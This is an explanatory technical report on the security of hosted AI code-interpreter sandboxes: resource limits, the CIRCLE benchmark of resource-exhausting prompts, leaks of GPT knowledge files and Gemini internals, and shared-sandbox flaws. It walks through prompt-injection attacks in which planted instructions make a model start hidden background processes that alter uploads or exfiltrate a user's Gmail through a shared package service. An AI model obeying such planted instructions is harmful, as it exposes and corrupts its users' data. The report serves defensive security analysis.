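*cpu.max* holds two numbers in microseconds, a quota and a period. The group may use up to its quota of processor time in each period, so its share of the machine is the quota divided by the period. A quota of 50,000 microseconds in a period of 100,000 gives the following:

50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5 of a core

If the provider also stops the code after 60 seconds, the code can use at most 60 × 0.5 = 30 seconds of processor time. More threads don't raise this limit, because four threads on four cores would use up the 50,000 microseconds in the first 12,500 and then wait for the remaining 87,500.

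A provider can also use *cpu.weight*, which divides processor time only among groups that have work to run. If 400 sessions with equal weights were all busy on a 64-core host, each would get 0.16 of a core, but a single busy session could use the whole machine. Weights waste less capacity than quotas, but quotas make speed more predictable and stop one session from heating up an otherwise idle host for hours.

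A program that sleeps uses almost no processor time but keeps its memory, so limits on memory and processor time may never stop it. A provider therefore also needs a wall-clock timeout, which limits elapsed time. Rivet, a company that sells software for running AI agents, includes both kinds of limit in the sample configuration in its *Resource Limits* documentation. The sample gives JavaScript 30 seconds of active processor time with no limit on elapsed time, and gives Python 300 seconds of elapsed time.

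The provider should enforce the timeout from outside the sandbox, because code inside could switch off a timer there. On Linux, the provider's software can write 1 to the control group's *cgroup.kill* file, and the kernel then kills every process in the group. This includes processes that are just starting, so a fork bomb can't escape by creating new ones.

A short time limit reduces the resources wasted on runaway loops but also stops some legitimate analyses of large files. Google's *Code execution*, which documents the interpreter in the Gemini API, gives a maximum of 30 seconds. Google Cloud's *Code Execution troubleshooting* gives 300 seconds for a separate sandbox product and advises customers to split up longer work. In the newest version of Anthropic's tool, the description that Claude receives mentions a 90-second limit on certain pieces of Python, so that Claude can plan long calculations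 around it.

### Four hundred sessions on one host

Capping each session's memory doesn't guarantee that all the sessions will fit on the host. Suppose a host has 256 GiB of memory and runs 400 sessions, each capped at 1 GiB. Together, the sessions could try to use 400 GiB, which is 144 GiB more than the host has. Linux allows the limits of several control groups to add up to more memory than the machine has.

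A provider might deliberately put 400 sessions, each limited to 1 GiB, on a host with 256 GiB of memory. Most users upload small files, and if the average session uses 300 MiB, all 400 need only about 117 GiB. The host has enough memory until the average reaches about 655 MiB, or somewhat less because the host itself needs some. But if about half of the sessions filled their 1 GiB and the rest stayed at 300 MiB, the host would run out, although no session had exceeded its limit. The kernel might then kill a process belonging to any customer, or one of the provider's own services.

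The missing control is admission control, a check before each new session that the host has room for it. If the host doesn't have room, the provider starts the session on another host, makes the user wait or refuses the request. The strictest version counts every session at its full memory cap. With 16 GiB reserved for the host, this machine would accept 240 sessions. They would typically use about 70 GiB, leaving most of the memory idle.

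Providers can run more sessions by admitting them based on measured use and keeping some capacity in reserve. The Linux kernel documentation describes setting *memory.high* limits that add up to more than the available memory as a viable strategy, because the kernel slows sessions that exceed their limits instead of killing them. This gives the provider's software time to grant more memory or end a session. When AWS released Firecracker, it made the broader claim that operators can safely oversubscribe all of a machine's computing resources.

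This is reasonable if customers' needs rise and fall independently, as they probably do on Lambda. An attacker can break that assumption by opening many sessions and filling them all at once. Admission control works best with a cap on how many sessions each account can run at a time. A provider can also spread an account's sessions over many hosts, although attackers with many accounts can get around both measures. Even then, the provider can protect its own services by using cgroups to reserve memory that the kernel will not take away.

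### Disk space, output and idle sessions

*io.max* limits how fast a session writes, but not how much it stores. At 50 MB a second, a session could write 180 GB in an hour. A full disk can stop every sandbox on the host from saving files, so a provider also needs a disk quota, a cap on stored data. A container's writable layer is normally on the host's disk, and some file systems can limit its size. A microVM's virtual disk has a fixed size. Files that a sandbox keeps in memory count towards its memory cap.

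Printed output needs its own limit because the software that collects it usually runs outside the sandbox, where the sandbox's memory cap doesn't apply. A loop that prints forever could exhaust that software's memory. By default, Rivet keeps at most 1,024 events or 1 MiB of a process's output for later replay. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists an error for commands whose output is too large.

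The output also goes to the model as text. Models read text in tokens, short pieces that average about four characters in English, so 1 MiB of output is roughly 260,000 tokens. The customer normally pays for these tokens, and they may exceed the amount of text the model can process at once.

Idle sessions use resources too. After the sales script has run, the table stays in memory while the user reads the answer or is away. OpenAI's 20-minute limit frees that memory, but any operation on the sandbox restarts the countdown, even a request for its details. OpenAI's *Create container* confirms that the countdown runs from the last activity. A customer's program that checks a session every 19 minutes could therefore keep it open without running any code.

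Anthropic saves the state of a sandbox after about five minutes without use and restores it when the next request arrives. This presumably lets the host reuse the memory much sooner but briefly delays the user. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution*, a sandbox can keep its state for up to 14 days, and each run of code resets the time it has left.

### Firecracker's rate limiters

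A host's *io.max* setting covers disks but not network traffic. Firecracker's virtual disks and network cards have built-in rate limiters. These are part of the monitor, so code that takes over the guest kernel can't change them.

They use a token bucket. (These tokens are unrelated to a language model's.) *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, defines a bucket by its fill rate *r* and its capacity *B*max. Tokens flow into the bucket at *r* per second until it is full. A request of size *S* can proceed only if the bucket holds at least *S* tokens, which it then removes. For example, a bucket that holds 10 MB and refills completely in 100 milliseconds allows 100 MB a second over the long run. After a pause, the guest can send 10 MB at once. Loading a spreadsheet would therefore feel fast, but an hour-long copy would be held to about 100 MB a second.

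Cloud Hypervisor, another monitor, reuses Firecracker's rate-limiting code. Its *I/O Throttling* document explains that operators can limit bytes per second and operations per second separately. The limit on operations is useful because a guest can keep the monitor busy with many tiny requests that move little data. A limit of 100 MB a second alone would still allow about 25,000 requests of 4 KB every second.

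AWS found these limiters sufficient for its own services, although Agache and colleagues acknowledged that the limiters are considerably less flexible than cgroups. An operator can use both, because the jailer accepts cgroup settings and other resource limits for each microVM, according to Firecracker's documentation.

### What the providers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google divide up these limits differently. Google has two products, the interpreter in the Gemini API and the Google Cloud sandbox, which developers can use with any model. Google Cloud's *Code Execution quickstart* gives the sandbox's memory and processor sizes. The table's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are from November 2026, and those for the Gemini API are from September.

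| Limit | OpenAI Code Interpreter | Anthropic code execution | Gemini API code execution | Google Cloud sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 GB by default, or 4, 16 or 64 GB | 5 GiB | None listed | 1.5 GB by default, or 4 GB |
| Processors | None listed | 1 | None listed | 2 virtual processors by default, or 4 |
| Disk or files | None listed | 5 GiB of disk | Uploads must fit in the model's context window | 100 MB of files per request or response |
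| Longest run | None listed | 90 seconds for some Python code, plus an unspecified limit on each call | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Unused sessions | End after 20 minutes | Saved after about 5 minutes, expire 30 days after creation | None listed | State kept for up to 14 days |

OpenAI almost certainly enforces limits on processor time and disk space that its documentation omits, since a provider selling 64 GB sandboxes without them would soon have trouble. Keeping the limits unpublished does little for security, because anyone with an account can measure them by running code. It mainly inconveniences developers, who discover a limit when a customer's analysis fails.

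The Gemini API has the shortest time limit, at 30 seconds, which is enough for the sales script but not for much machine learning. OpenAI offers by far the most memory but charges more for it, which discourages customers from reserving 64 GB for simple calculations.

### The CIRCLE benchmark

*Running in CIRCLE* (Chua, July 2025) tested hosted interpreters with CIRCLE, a benchmark of 1,260 prompts about exhausting processor time, memory or disk space.

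Sixty direct prompts, 20 for each resource, openly ask for wasteful work, such as repeating a pointless calculation for a minute or two. The other 1,200 are indirect. Chua made them by putting each of 20 cover stories in front of each of 60 requests that use up a resource while appearing to have another purpose. One cover story presents the task as a load test for tuning a system that adds servers automatically. OpenAI's o3-pro model helped write the prompts, and a person reviewed them.

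Chua sent the prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google, with each company's own interpreter switched on. If a model wrote code, the interpreter ran it. GPT-4.1 then read the response, the code and the output, and sorted each case into one of six outcomes:

- refusal, in which the model declined;
- reframe, in which it offered a safer alternative;
- follow-up, in which it asked for more information;
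- incorrect code, which did not work or did less than the prompt required;
- fulfilled, in which the code did the task successfully;
- timeout, in which the code ran past the time limit.

| Model | Timeout | Fulfilled | Timeout or fulfilled | Incorrect code | Follow-up | Reframe | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 65.1% | 19.8% | 84.9% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
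| o4-mini | 12.2% | 70.2% | 82.4% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 53.0% | 20.3% | 73.3% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 20.9% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 10.8% | 26.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.0% | 43.7% | 60.7% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.8% | 38.2% | 53.0% | 6.3% | 37.1% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.3% | 16.4% | 44.7% | 37.9% | 14.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

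No model refused more than 7.1% of the prompts. The "Timeout or fulfilled" column gives the share of prompts for which the model wrote code that did the task or ran out of time trying. It ranges from 45% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview.

Chua concludes that indirect prompts substantially weaken the models' defenses, but the results better support the finding that the models mostly did not refuse either kind of prompt. o4-mini refused 7.4% of the indirect prompts and none of the direct ones, although a successful disguise should reduce refusals. Chua also reports that indirect prompts caused far more timeouts, 29.3% against 6.7%, but those figures match only the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, 83.3% of the direct prompts timed out, compared with 64.2% of the indirect ones. Each model received only 60 direct prompts, so small differences mean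 little.

Another weakness of the method is that GPT-4.1 judged its own answers along with those of the other models. The paper also gives its time limit as five minutes in one place and three in another. Whichever is right, Google's interpreter stopped code after 30 seconds, which probably explains why the Gemini models timed out so often.

All seven models are now superseded. OpenAI's and Google's interpreter documentation currently uses GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples. The percentages in the table may be too high or too low for today's assistants, because newer models may recognise more wasteful requests but also write working code more often.

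### Wasteful code and harm to the provider

CIRCLE measured whether a model agreed to run wasteful code and what happened to that code in the sandbox. It did not measure whether the host slowed down, other customers lost anything or the provider had to intervene. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory and no network access, to avoid causing real damage. A "fulfilled" result therefore usually means a customer used the resources a session includes.

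A timeout is even less alarming for the provider, because it can mean that the limit worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 65.1% looks like the worst result in the table if each timeout counts as a successful attack. If Google's 30-second limit ended those runs, the limit was effective, and each run used at most half a minute of Google's computing time. Chua interprets o4-mini's 70.2% as severe susceptibility, but it also reflects the model's skill at writing the code it was told to write.

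Some of these requests are also legitimate, since engineers run load tests and a customer who pays for a 64 GB sandbox may want to fill it. A model can't reliably tell such a customer from an attacker by the wording of the request, so refusals add at best a little to the limits the host enforces.

The provider is harmed only if something else also goes wrong, such as a missing cap, too many sessions on one host or a resource that no cap covers. *Locked In, Leaked Out* found an uncapped resource of this kind: gVisor sandboxes slowed one another by competing for a lock in the host's kernel. Limiting each session's processor time would probably reduce that effect without removing it. In Trail of Bits' 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber crashed a Firecracker host through known Linux flaws. The remedy is to install the fixes, because memory and processor caps don't prevent such a crash. These tests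 are better evidence than CIRCLE of the danger to other customers, because they measured what happened outside the sandbox.

### Attacks on the customer's bill

Limits that protect the provider can still leave a customer with a large bill. Suppose a developer offers a free assistant with an interpreter on a public website and pays the provider for each session and token. A hostile visitor can use a script to request heavy calculations all day. Every sandbox stays within its limits, and the provider charges the developer for the work. Security researchers often call this a denial-of-wallet attack.

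OpenAI lists a limit of 100 Code Interpreter requests a minute for each organisation. If a visitor used all of them and the developer's software opened a new session each time, the sessions would cost $180 an hour at the smallest size ($0.03 each) or $11,520 an hour at 64 GB ($1.92 each). The visitor can't choose the size unless the developer's software allows it, so leaving the default size in place is a simple precaution.

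Anthropic charges by time instead. An organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month and then pays $0.05 an hour for each container, with a minimum of five minutes. A hundred containers running continuously for 30 days would cost about $3,500, so an attacker would have to work much harder to run up a large bill. If a request includes files, Anthropic bills for container time even when Claude runs no code. Code execution is free if the request includes Anthropic's current web search or web fetch tool.

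Tokens may cost more than the computing does. Google does not charge separately for running code in the Gemini API, but it bills the code and its output as tokens. If the code fails, the model may rewrite it up to five times, and each attempt adds to the bill. An attacker could therefore run up the bill while barely using the processor, by finding tasks that fail repeatedly or print a lot. A badly designed agent can run up its owner's bill in the same way by accident. An attacker could also plant text in a document telling the model to keep recalculating, at the expense of whoever uploaded it.

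The developer is best placed to limit excessive use, because the provider normally sees only one paying customer and not the individual visitors. The developer's software can limit how many questions each visitor may ask and how many times the model may run code before answering. It can also reuse a visitor's session instead of opening a new one. Requiring visitors to sign in makes these limits harder to evade.

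Providers limit how much each customer can use their services. OpenAI caps requests, Anthropic's tool returns an error when a customer uses it too often, and Google Cloud sets quotas for each customer's project. *Pricing & Limits*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's agent service, also mentions limits on an organisation's total spending.

A spending limit caps the loss, but it also lets a hostile visitor cause a denial of service by using up the month's budget. After that, the assistant stops working for everyone. Limits on each visitor should therefore take effect long before the overall limit does, with an alert to the developer in between.

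## What code can see inside its own sandbox

Even with isolation and resource limits, a model-written program can usually list the folders in its sandbox, read the system's settings and copy the programs it finds. A Python script has to read Python and its libraries to run, so this access is a vulnerability only when the person directing the code obtains something that its owner did not intend them to have.

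The seriousness of a discovery therefore depends on whose content it is. A sandbox can hold four kinds. (A builder is someone who sets up a custom assistant for others to use.)

| Content | Who loses if users read it | When access is a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Public software, such as Linux and pandas | Nobody | Rarely, though version numbers can help an attacker choose an exploit |
| The provider's private material, such as its own programs | The provider | When the provider has not cleared it for release |
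| A builder's files, such as a price list | The builder | When the builder had reason to expect privacy |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | The owner of the account they open | Almost always, unless they belong to the user |

### The file listing in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Marco Figueroa, who manages 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, asked ChatGPT to tidy up some Python code and received an error about a missing folder. Figueroa suspected that the code was running on a real system and asked ChatGPT in plain English to list its files, which it did. *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (Figueroa, 2024) also describes uploading, running and moving files, and highlights a hidden folder named *.openai_internal*.

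Much of the listing was ordinary Debian, a freely available version of Linux, but the hidden folder held OpenAI's own material. According to Incoherency's *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, the folder contained a web application that runs inside the sandbox, presumably the one that Trend Micro thought receives the model's code.

Figueroa had hoped for a bounty of up to $20,000, but under OpenAI's rules, running code inside the sandbox is an intended feature. OpenAI told the security news site Dark Reading that it saw no vulnerability or unexpected behaviour, and that the research contained "technical inaccuracies". In Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, Figueroa called the access "a pure design flaw" and argued that the details could help attackers escape the sandbox.

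OpenAI has the stronger argument about these files, since Figueroa crossed no boundary and obtained nobody else's data. Figueroa is right that inspecting a sandbox helps attackers. Lahav's escape from Copilot began with an inspection that turned up a start-up script an ordinary user could edit. But the flaw was the edit permission, and hiding the script would only have delayed its discovery.

### Files that builders attached to GPTs

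OpenAI's argument is weaker for files that belong to someone else. In November 2023 it began letting customers make their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. A builder writes instructions for a GPT and can attach up to 20 "knowledge" files for it to consult. Within days, users found that they could download these files by asking for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) gave the example of Levels.fyi, a salary comparison company, whose GPT let users download its spreadsheet of pay at technology companies. By 14 November OpenAI had added a warning for builders that users could download files if Code Interpreter was on.

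ChatGPT copies a GPT's knowledge files into the sandbox as soon as Code Interpreter runs, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, which also reported that GPTs could read one another's files there. OpenAI later blocked users, but not builders, from downloading the originals. Code in the sandbox could still read a knowledge file and save its contents as a new file for the user to download.

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, tested this on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files.

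| | Code Interpreter on | Code Interpreter off |
|---|---|---|
| GPTs tested | 296 | 154 |
| GPTs that gave up original files | 284 (95.95%) | 0 |
| Files obtained | 1,177 of 1,266 | 0 of 587 |

From these results and their data on the GPT Store, Shen and colleagues estimated that about 80,000 GPTs were exposed. They also checked 566 PDF files they had obtained and judged that 163 infringed copyright, including books from major publishers and internal documents of a listed company. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenAI Custom GPTs* warns that employees may also upload personal data or credentials by mistake.

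Of the 12 GPTs that resisted, six were faulty and six had instructions from their builders not to reveal the files. Such instructions are unreliable. When Shen and colleagues tried three of them on test GPTs, the most explicit one protected every file in most of the GPTs but allowed one in four files to be downloaded from another. Turning off Code Interpreter stopped all downloads.

However, the files also leaked by routes outside the sandbox. ChatGPT's search tool sent the full text of 55.3% of the files in the tested GPTs to the user's browser, where anyone who inspected the connection could read it. In *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025) inspected such traffic for popular GPTs and recovered 3,645 files from 618 of the 1,331 GPTs that had files, including a bank's internal audit records.

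OpenAI told Dark Reading that it warns builders in the interface and in its documentation, which told them not to include "information you do not want the user to know". It acknowledged the report from Shen and colleagues. The warning is clear, but OpenAI added it only after the first downloads. Its later block on downloads suggests that it did not want users to have the original files. Figueroa objected that organisations had put confidential information into GPTs "thinking it's not available to everyone", and the six builders who wrote secrecy instructions clearly expected some privacy. Code Interpreter worked as OpenAI designed it, but this is a vulnerability because the download block was an access control that failed.

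The guidance has since become less clear. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* recommends knowledge files for "internal content" and doesn't mention downloads. In *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the builder of a commercial GPT reported that the iPhone app opened the GPT's proprietary files. The builder had tested only with the account that created the GPT, so this doesn't show that customers could open them. The reply advised treating everything a GPT can reach as public and keeping private data on a separate server that returns only the answers.

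OpenAI is retiring GPTs. The standard date for Enterprise customers is 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Builders can move their instructions and knowledge into plugins, which bundle reusable instructions with connections to outside services. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can access only what its connection permits. A price list should therefore be safer on a connected service that checks each user's rights than in a knowledge file. Copying the file into the plugin probably recreates the old problem.

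### Claude's skills folder

In October 2025 Willison asked Claude for a compressed copy of the folder */mnt/skills*, downloaded it and published the contents. The folder held Anthropic's instructions for working with PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, along with dozens of Python scripts. Another user, Jesse Vincent, had learned of the folder by asking Claude about its new abilities.

The instructions and scripts were private only in that Anthropic had written them and not advertised them. Both have to be in the sandbox because Claude reads the instructions and the sandbox runs the scripts. Willison praised their quality and thought Anthropic had "presumably deliberately" left them visible. Anthropic announced skills as a product soon afterwards, which supports that reading. This was not a vulnerability, because nobody else's data was involved.

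ChatGPT users made a similar discovery. Skadilabs' *Playing in the ChatGPT Sandbox* describes the surprise online when someone had ChatGPT compress its */home/oai* folder.

Customer-written skills can raise the same question as knowledge files. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes skills as sets of instructions, supporting files and code that colleagues can share across a workspace. OpenAI scans uploaded skills for risky content, which protects the people who install a skill but not an author who puts a secret in one.

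### Google's source code in Gemini's sandbox

Google's case shows that a provider can review its sandbox and still expose something by accident. In 2024 Google invited security researchers to Las Vegas to attack a preview of Gemini, its AI assistant, and offered $100,000 for an escape from its gVisor sandbox. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes how Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, at the suggestion of Google's security team, searched inside the sandbox for data that should not have been there instead of trying to escape.

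Researchers found a 579 MB program in Gemini's sandbox that contained the interpreter. The sandbox blocked every outside connection, so they had their code print the program as text, one piece at a time, and reassembled it on their own computer. The program included folders from google3, Google's internal code repository. Those folders held the Python code through which the sandbox calls services such as Google Flights, and a marker meant to detect attempts to copy the code.

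Google replied that its security team had approved this Python code for public exposure well before launch, so the source code in Carta's headline was not the flaw. The program also contained confidential definitions of the messages that Google's internal systems exchange, including how Google classifies user data and represents credentials and permissions. The definitions held no user data, but Google had never meant to release them. An automated build step adds such definitions whenever it detects that a program may need them, but this program did not need them.

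Google treated the definitions as a real leak and gave Carta and Gardner the event's top award. Both decisions were right by the table's test, because Google had cleared the Python code but not the definitions. A source code review can't catch what the build adds later, so a provider also has to inspect the finished sandbox.

### SandboxEval

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote *SandboxEval*, a set of 51 small Python programs that can do part of this inspection by trying things hostile code might try on a Linux system. They ran the programs on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor, as an ordinary user, with resource limits and almost no network access.

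| Group | Tests | Examples | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing information | 19 | Listing files, reading settings, identifying the processor | Mostly possible, but sensors, other users and their processes were hidden |
| Changing the file system | 17 | Renaming, deleting or taking ownership of files | Writing possible only in the folders for temporary files and process information |
| External communication | 8 | Web requests, email, uploads to cloud storage | All denied |
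| Dangerous operations | 7 | Gaining root, filling the disk, shutting the system down | All denied |

For comparison, Rabin and colleagues ran tests directly on a researcher's laptop, where every attempt at outside communication succeeded, as did the forced shutdown. According to the paper, researchers under deadline pressure sometimes run model-written code this way.

The most important finding on Dyff was that the tests could read all the environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to each program. These included keys, network addresses and cryptographic hashes. The paper doesn't report what the keys opened or whether an outsider could have used them. The discovery led to a review of whether the container needed the variables.

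SandboxEval tests whether code can read something, not whether it should be able to. It marks both the processor's model and an access key as "accessed", so a person has to judge which results are serious. The denials are also weaker evidence than they look because Rabin and colleagues, to avoid damage, did not actually delete system files or fill the disk. They checked whether the code had the necessary permissions and inferred whether the actions would succeed. They also tested only one sandboxed platform, which was not a commercial chat assistant's interpreter.

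### Nothing that the user may not read

These cases support the rule that a sandbox should contain only what its user is allowed to read. If the assistant is open to the public, the sandbox should contain only what the builder would be willing to publish.

Blocking the ways data can leave the sandbox is a poor substitute for this rule, because a hosted interpreter exists to return results to its user. Code got around OpenAI's download block by copying the blocked files, and code in Gemini's sandbox sent out 579 MB through its printed output without a network connection. File permissions inside the sandbox may help, but those in Copilot's sandbox failed.

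Dyff applies the rule to data by checking that the person who started a job may access a data set before attaching a read-only copy to the container. But its environment variables contain keys, which shows how easily an operator can follow the rule for files and overlook settings.

A company that wants model-written code to use its private pricing library can install the library in the sandbox if the users are employees who may read it anyway. If the users are customers, the company should assume that they can copy the library. Compiling it makes it harder to read, but Carta and Gardner recovered whole folders from a compiled program with a standard tool.

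The company can instead run the library on its own server and let the sandbox send product details and receive prices. Each call then takes longer, the sandbox needs a network route to the server, and a customer might still work out the pricing formula from many prices. For some libraries, these drawbacks will be too great, and the company will have to accept disclosure or not offer the feature.

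Willison (2026) reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment* that ChatGPT's sandbox installs packages through OpenAI's internal servers. A similar server could hold the password to a company's private package collection and keep it out of the sandbox, but the user could still read any package installed there.

The rule works better for credentials, because code rarely needs to see a password to benefit from it. Developers often keep keys in environment variables so that they don't appear in source code or chats, but code running in the same environment can still read them, as the tests on Dyff showed. A safer design keeps the password in a program outside the sandbox, which checks the code's request and contacts the database itself.

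In rough outline, code in Gemini's sandbox wrote its requests to a local channel, and Google checked every tool call outside the sandbox. With Google's help, Carta and Gardner sometimes used prompt injection to reach a sandbox with access to more tools. They suspected that one internal function might let them read files on Google's own systems, but Google found that code in the sandbox could not call it.

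Keeping the password in a program outside the sandbox protects the password but not necessarily the database, since code in the sandbox can still request anything the program allows. The program therefore has to apply the user's own permissions to each request. If it uses one powerful account for everyone, a user could read other people's records without seeing the password.

The rule also permits some risky arrangements. A user may put a key to their own account in the sandbox, because they are entitled to read it. A prompt injection in an uploaded document could then make the code read the key for an attacker. If the task requires a key in the sandbox, the key should expire within minutes and open only what that task needs.

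## Separation between sessions, custom assistants and accounts

A sandbox may serve a single run of code, a whole conversation, or everyone who visits a company's website, but the rule that it should contain only what its user may read assumes that it has one user. The unit of isolation is whatever has a sandbox to itself. Code can usually read and change anything that earlier code in the same unit left behind, so the unit determines whose mistakes and attacks can affect whom.

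| Unit of isolation | What shares one sandbox | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Nothing, because every run of code starts clean | A provider that discards the sandbox after each run |
| Conversation | All the questions in one chat | OpenAI's automatic containers, in normal use |
| User | All of one person's chats and assistants | ChatGPT until May 2024 |
| Application | Everyone who uses one developer's product | A website that handles all its visitors' files in one container |
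| Account | All the staff and products of one customer of the provider | A company whose internal tools all use one container |

Providers must at least isolate accounts from one another, because different accounts usually belong to strangers. Isolating individual sessions or custom assistants also protects people from things they chose to use themselves, such as an untrusted assistant opened an hour after they uploaded their tax records.

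### Why providers reuse a sandbox

A fresh sandbox for every run of code would be the safest choice, but a user's second question often depends on the first. If the user asks for a chart of sales figures from a spreadsheet loaded earlier, a new sandbox would have to start Python, import pandas and load the spreadsheet again. Reuse is also cheaper for the customer. At OpenAI's lowest price of $0.03 a session, ten questions cost $0.03 in one sandbox and $0.30 in ten.

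Besides the loaded table, a reused sandbox keeps uploaded files, files the code has made, and any packages the code has installed, including any that change how an ordinary library behaves. Background processes also keep running after the code that started them has returned its answer. A user who lists the folder will see leftover files but probably not leftover processes.

A provider can keep some of this and drop the rest. For example, it could copy the user's files out after each answer, destroy the sandbox and put the files into a new one. That would end every background process and remove every installed package, but the provider would have to reload the data each time, and a harmful file would survive the move. Saving the whole machine, as a Firecracker snapshot does, preserves much more, including running processes, which should resume when the provider restores the session.

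### One sandbox for all of a person's GPTs

When OpenAI introduced GPTs in November 2023, ChatGPT gave each user one sandbox, shared between ordinary conversations and GPTs. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on his blog, Embrace The Red. He put a file in the sandbox from an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then opened a GPT made by someone else and had it list the files in its sandbox. The GPT's code found the same file, on a machine with the same name, and could overwrite it.

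A user who had analysed a spreadsheet of personal finances in ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's GPT had therefore given that GPT access to the spreadsheet. The sandbox had no internet connection, but a GPT could send text to its builder's server through a separate feature, so a malicious builder could probably collect what the code read. A GPT could also overwrite figures that the user later relied on in another chat.

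The shared sandbox also exposed builders' knowledge files, because another GPT could read them without going through the GPT that held them.

Each user still had a separate sandbox, so one person's files did not appear in a stranger's. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get the victim to open a malicious GPT before the session ended. Users could hardly judge that risk, because ChatGPT didn't show when a session would end and gave them no way to reset it. Rehberger had once used a Python command that seemed to force a reset, but it later stopped working.

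Rehberger reported the problem in early November 2023 and recommended a separate container for every GPT session. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but did not answer later queries, and Rehberger published after more than 90 days. By then, OpenAI's only change had been to turn Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. It fixed the underlying flaw in May 2024, about six months after the report. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, seemed not to share anything between chats, so the single sandbox was OpenAI's choice and not a requirement for every interpreter.

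### A background process that alters later uploads

Giving each conversation its own sandbox doesn't protect one part of a conversation from another. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes testing this in ChatGPT. Park had ChatGPT write a small program and leave it running in the background. The program watched for new documents and replaced their links, so that a Word or Excel file uploaded later in the session would send readers to a phishing site, which imitates a trusted website to steal passwords.

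The attacker needs only one successful prompt injection. If an uploaded document contains hidden instructions, the model might start such a program, and deleting the document would not stop it. Every file uploaded afterwards is exposed, however trustworthy its source. Users often share these files with colleagues or post them on a company wiki, which spreads the altered links further.

Park notes that the program stops when the session ends and ChatGPT resets the sandbox, though a session can last several hours. The attack is also limited because the program changes only the copy in the sandbox. The original on the user's computer stays intact, and the false links do harm only if the user downloads the altered copy. However, the model also reads the altered copy, so a similar program could change sales figures instead of links and cause a wrong answer without any download.

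The prompt that Park printed is a direct request to create and run the program. It shows what the sandbox permitted, but it is little evidence of how often hidden text in a document would make a current model do the same. The patch that Park dates to December 2024 fixed a separate flaw, in which a specially made spreadsheet caused an error that the sandbox's web application failed to handle.

Park recommends that providers disable background processes or restrict them to certain tasks. This would inconvenience programmers, who often start a web server in the background to test a site that the model has written. A provider could instead kill all leftover processes after each run of code, but the Jupyter kernel has to keep running to remember the user's variables, and code can leave work running inside it. Checking files also helps. The provider receives each upload before the sandbox does,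 so it can keep a record of the original and compare it with the file that comes back. This works for a file that should come back unchanged, but not for one that the user wanted the model to edit.

### A package service shared by every account

In both of these cases, the attacker's code was in the victim's own sandbox. Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, found a way to move data between sandboxes belonging to different accounts. It published the finding on 8 September 2026 as *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev.

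The route was the internal service from which ChatGPT's sandboxes installed packages. It ran JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product that stores copies of packages. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, explains that the credentials each sandbox used to download packages also let code attach notes to a stored file and read its existing notes. These notes, a form of metadata, normally record details like a package's origin.

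Every account's sandboxes used the same service, so code in one account could write a note that code in another could read moments later. The researchers split data too long for one note into pieces and reassembled it at the other end. Check Point called this a "shared clipboard", according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

Two cooperating users gain little from such a channel, since they could email each other. The channel becomes an attack when one account's owner doesn't know about it, which requires a planted instruction. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver one: a prompt the victim pastes into a chat, a shared conversation the victim opens and continues, and a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration.

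In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's task from the package service, retrieved email data from the victim's account, and left the result in the service for the attacker's sandbox to collect. The attacker didn't need the victim's password or their own server.

The sandbox itself presumably had no connection to Gmail. ChatGPT reads mail through a connected app outside the sandbox, and the model can then put the text into the code it writes. A provider that checks only what it places in the sandbox will therefore miss some of the data at risk, because the model can bring in data from anything the user has connected. Divya names Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub as other possible sources, along with uploaded files and the chat history.

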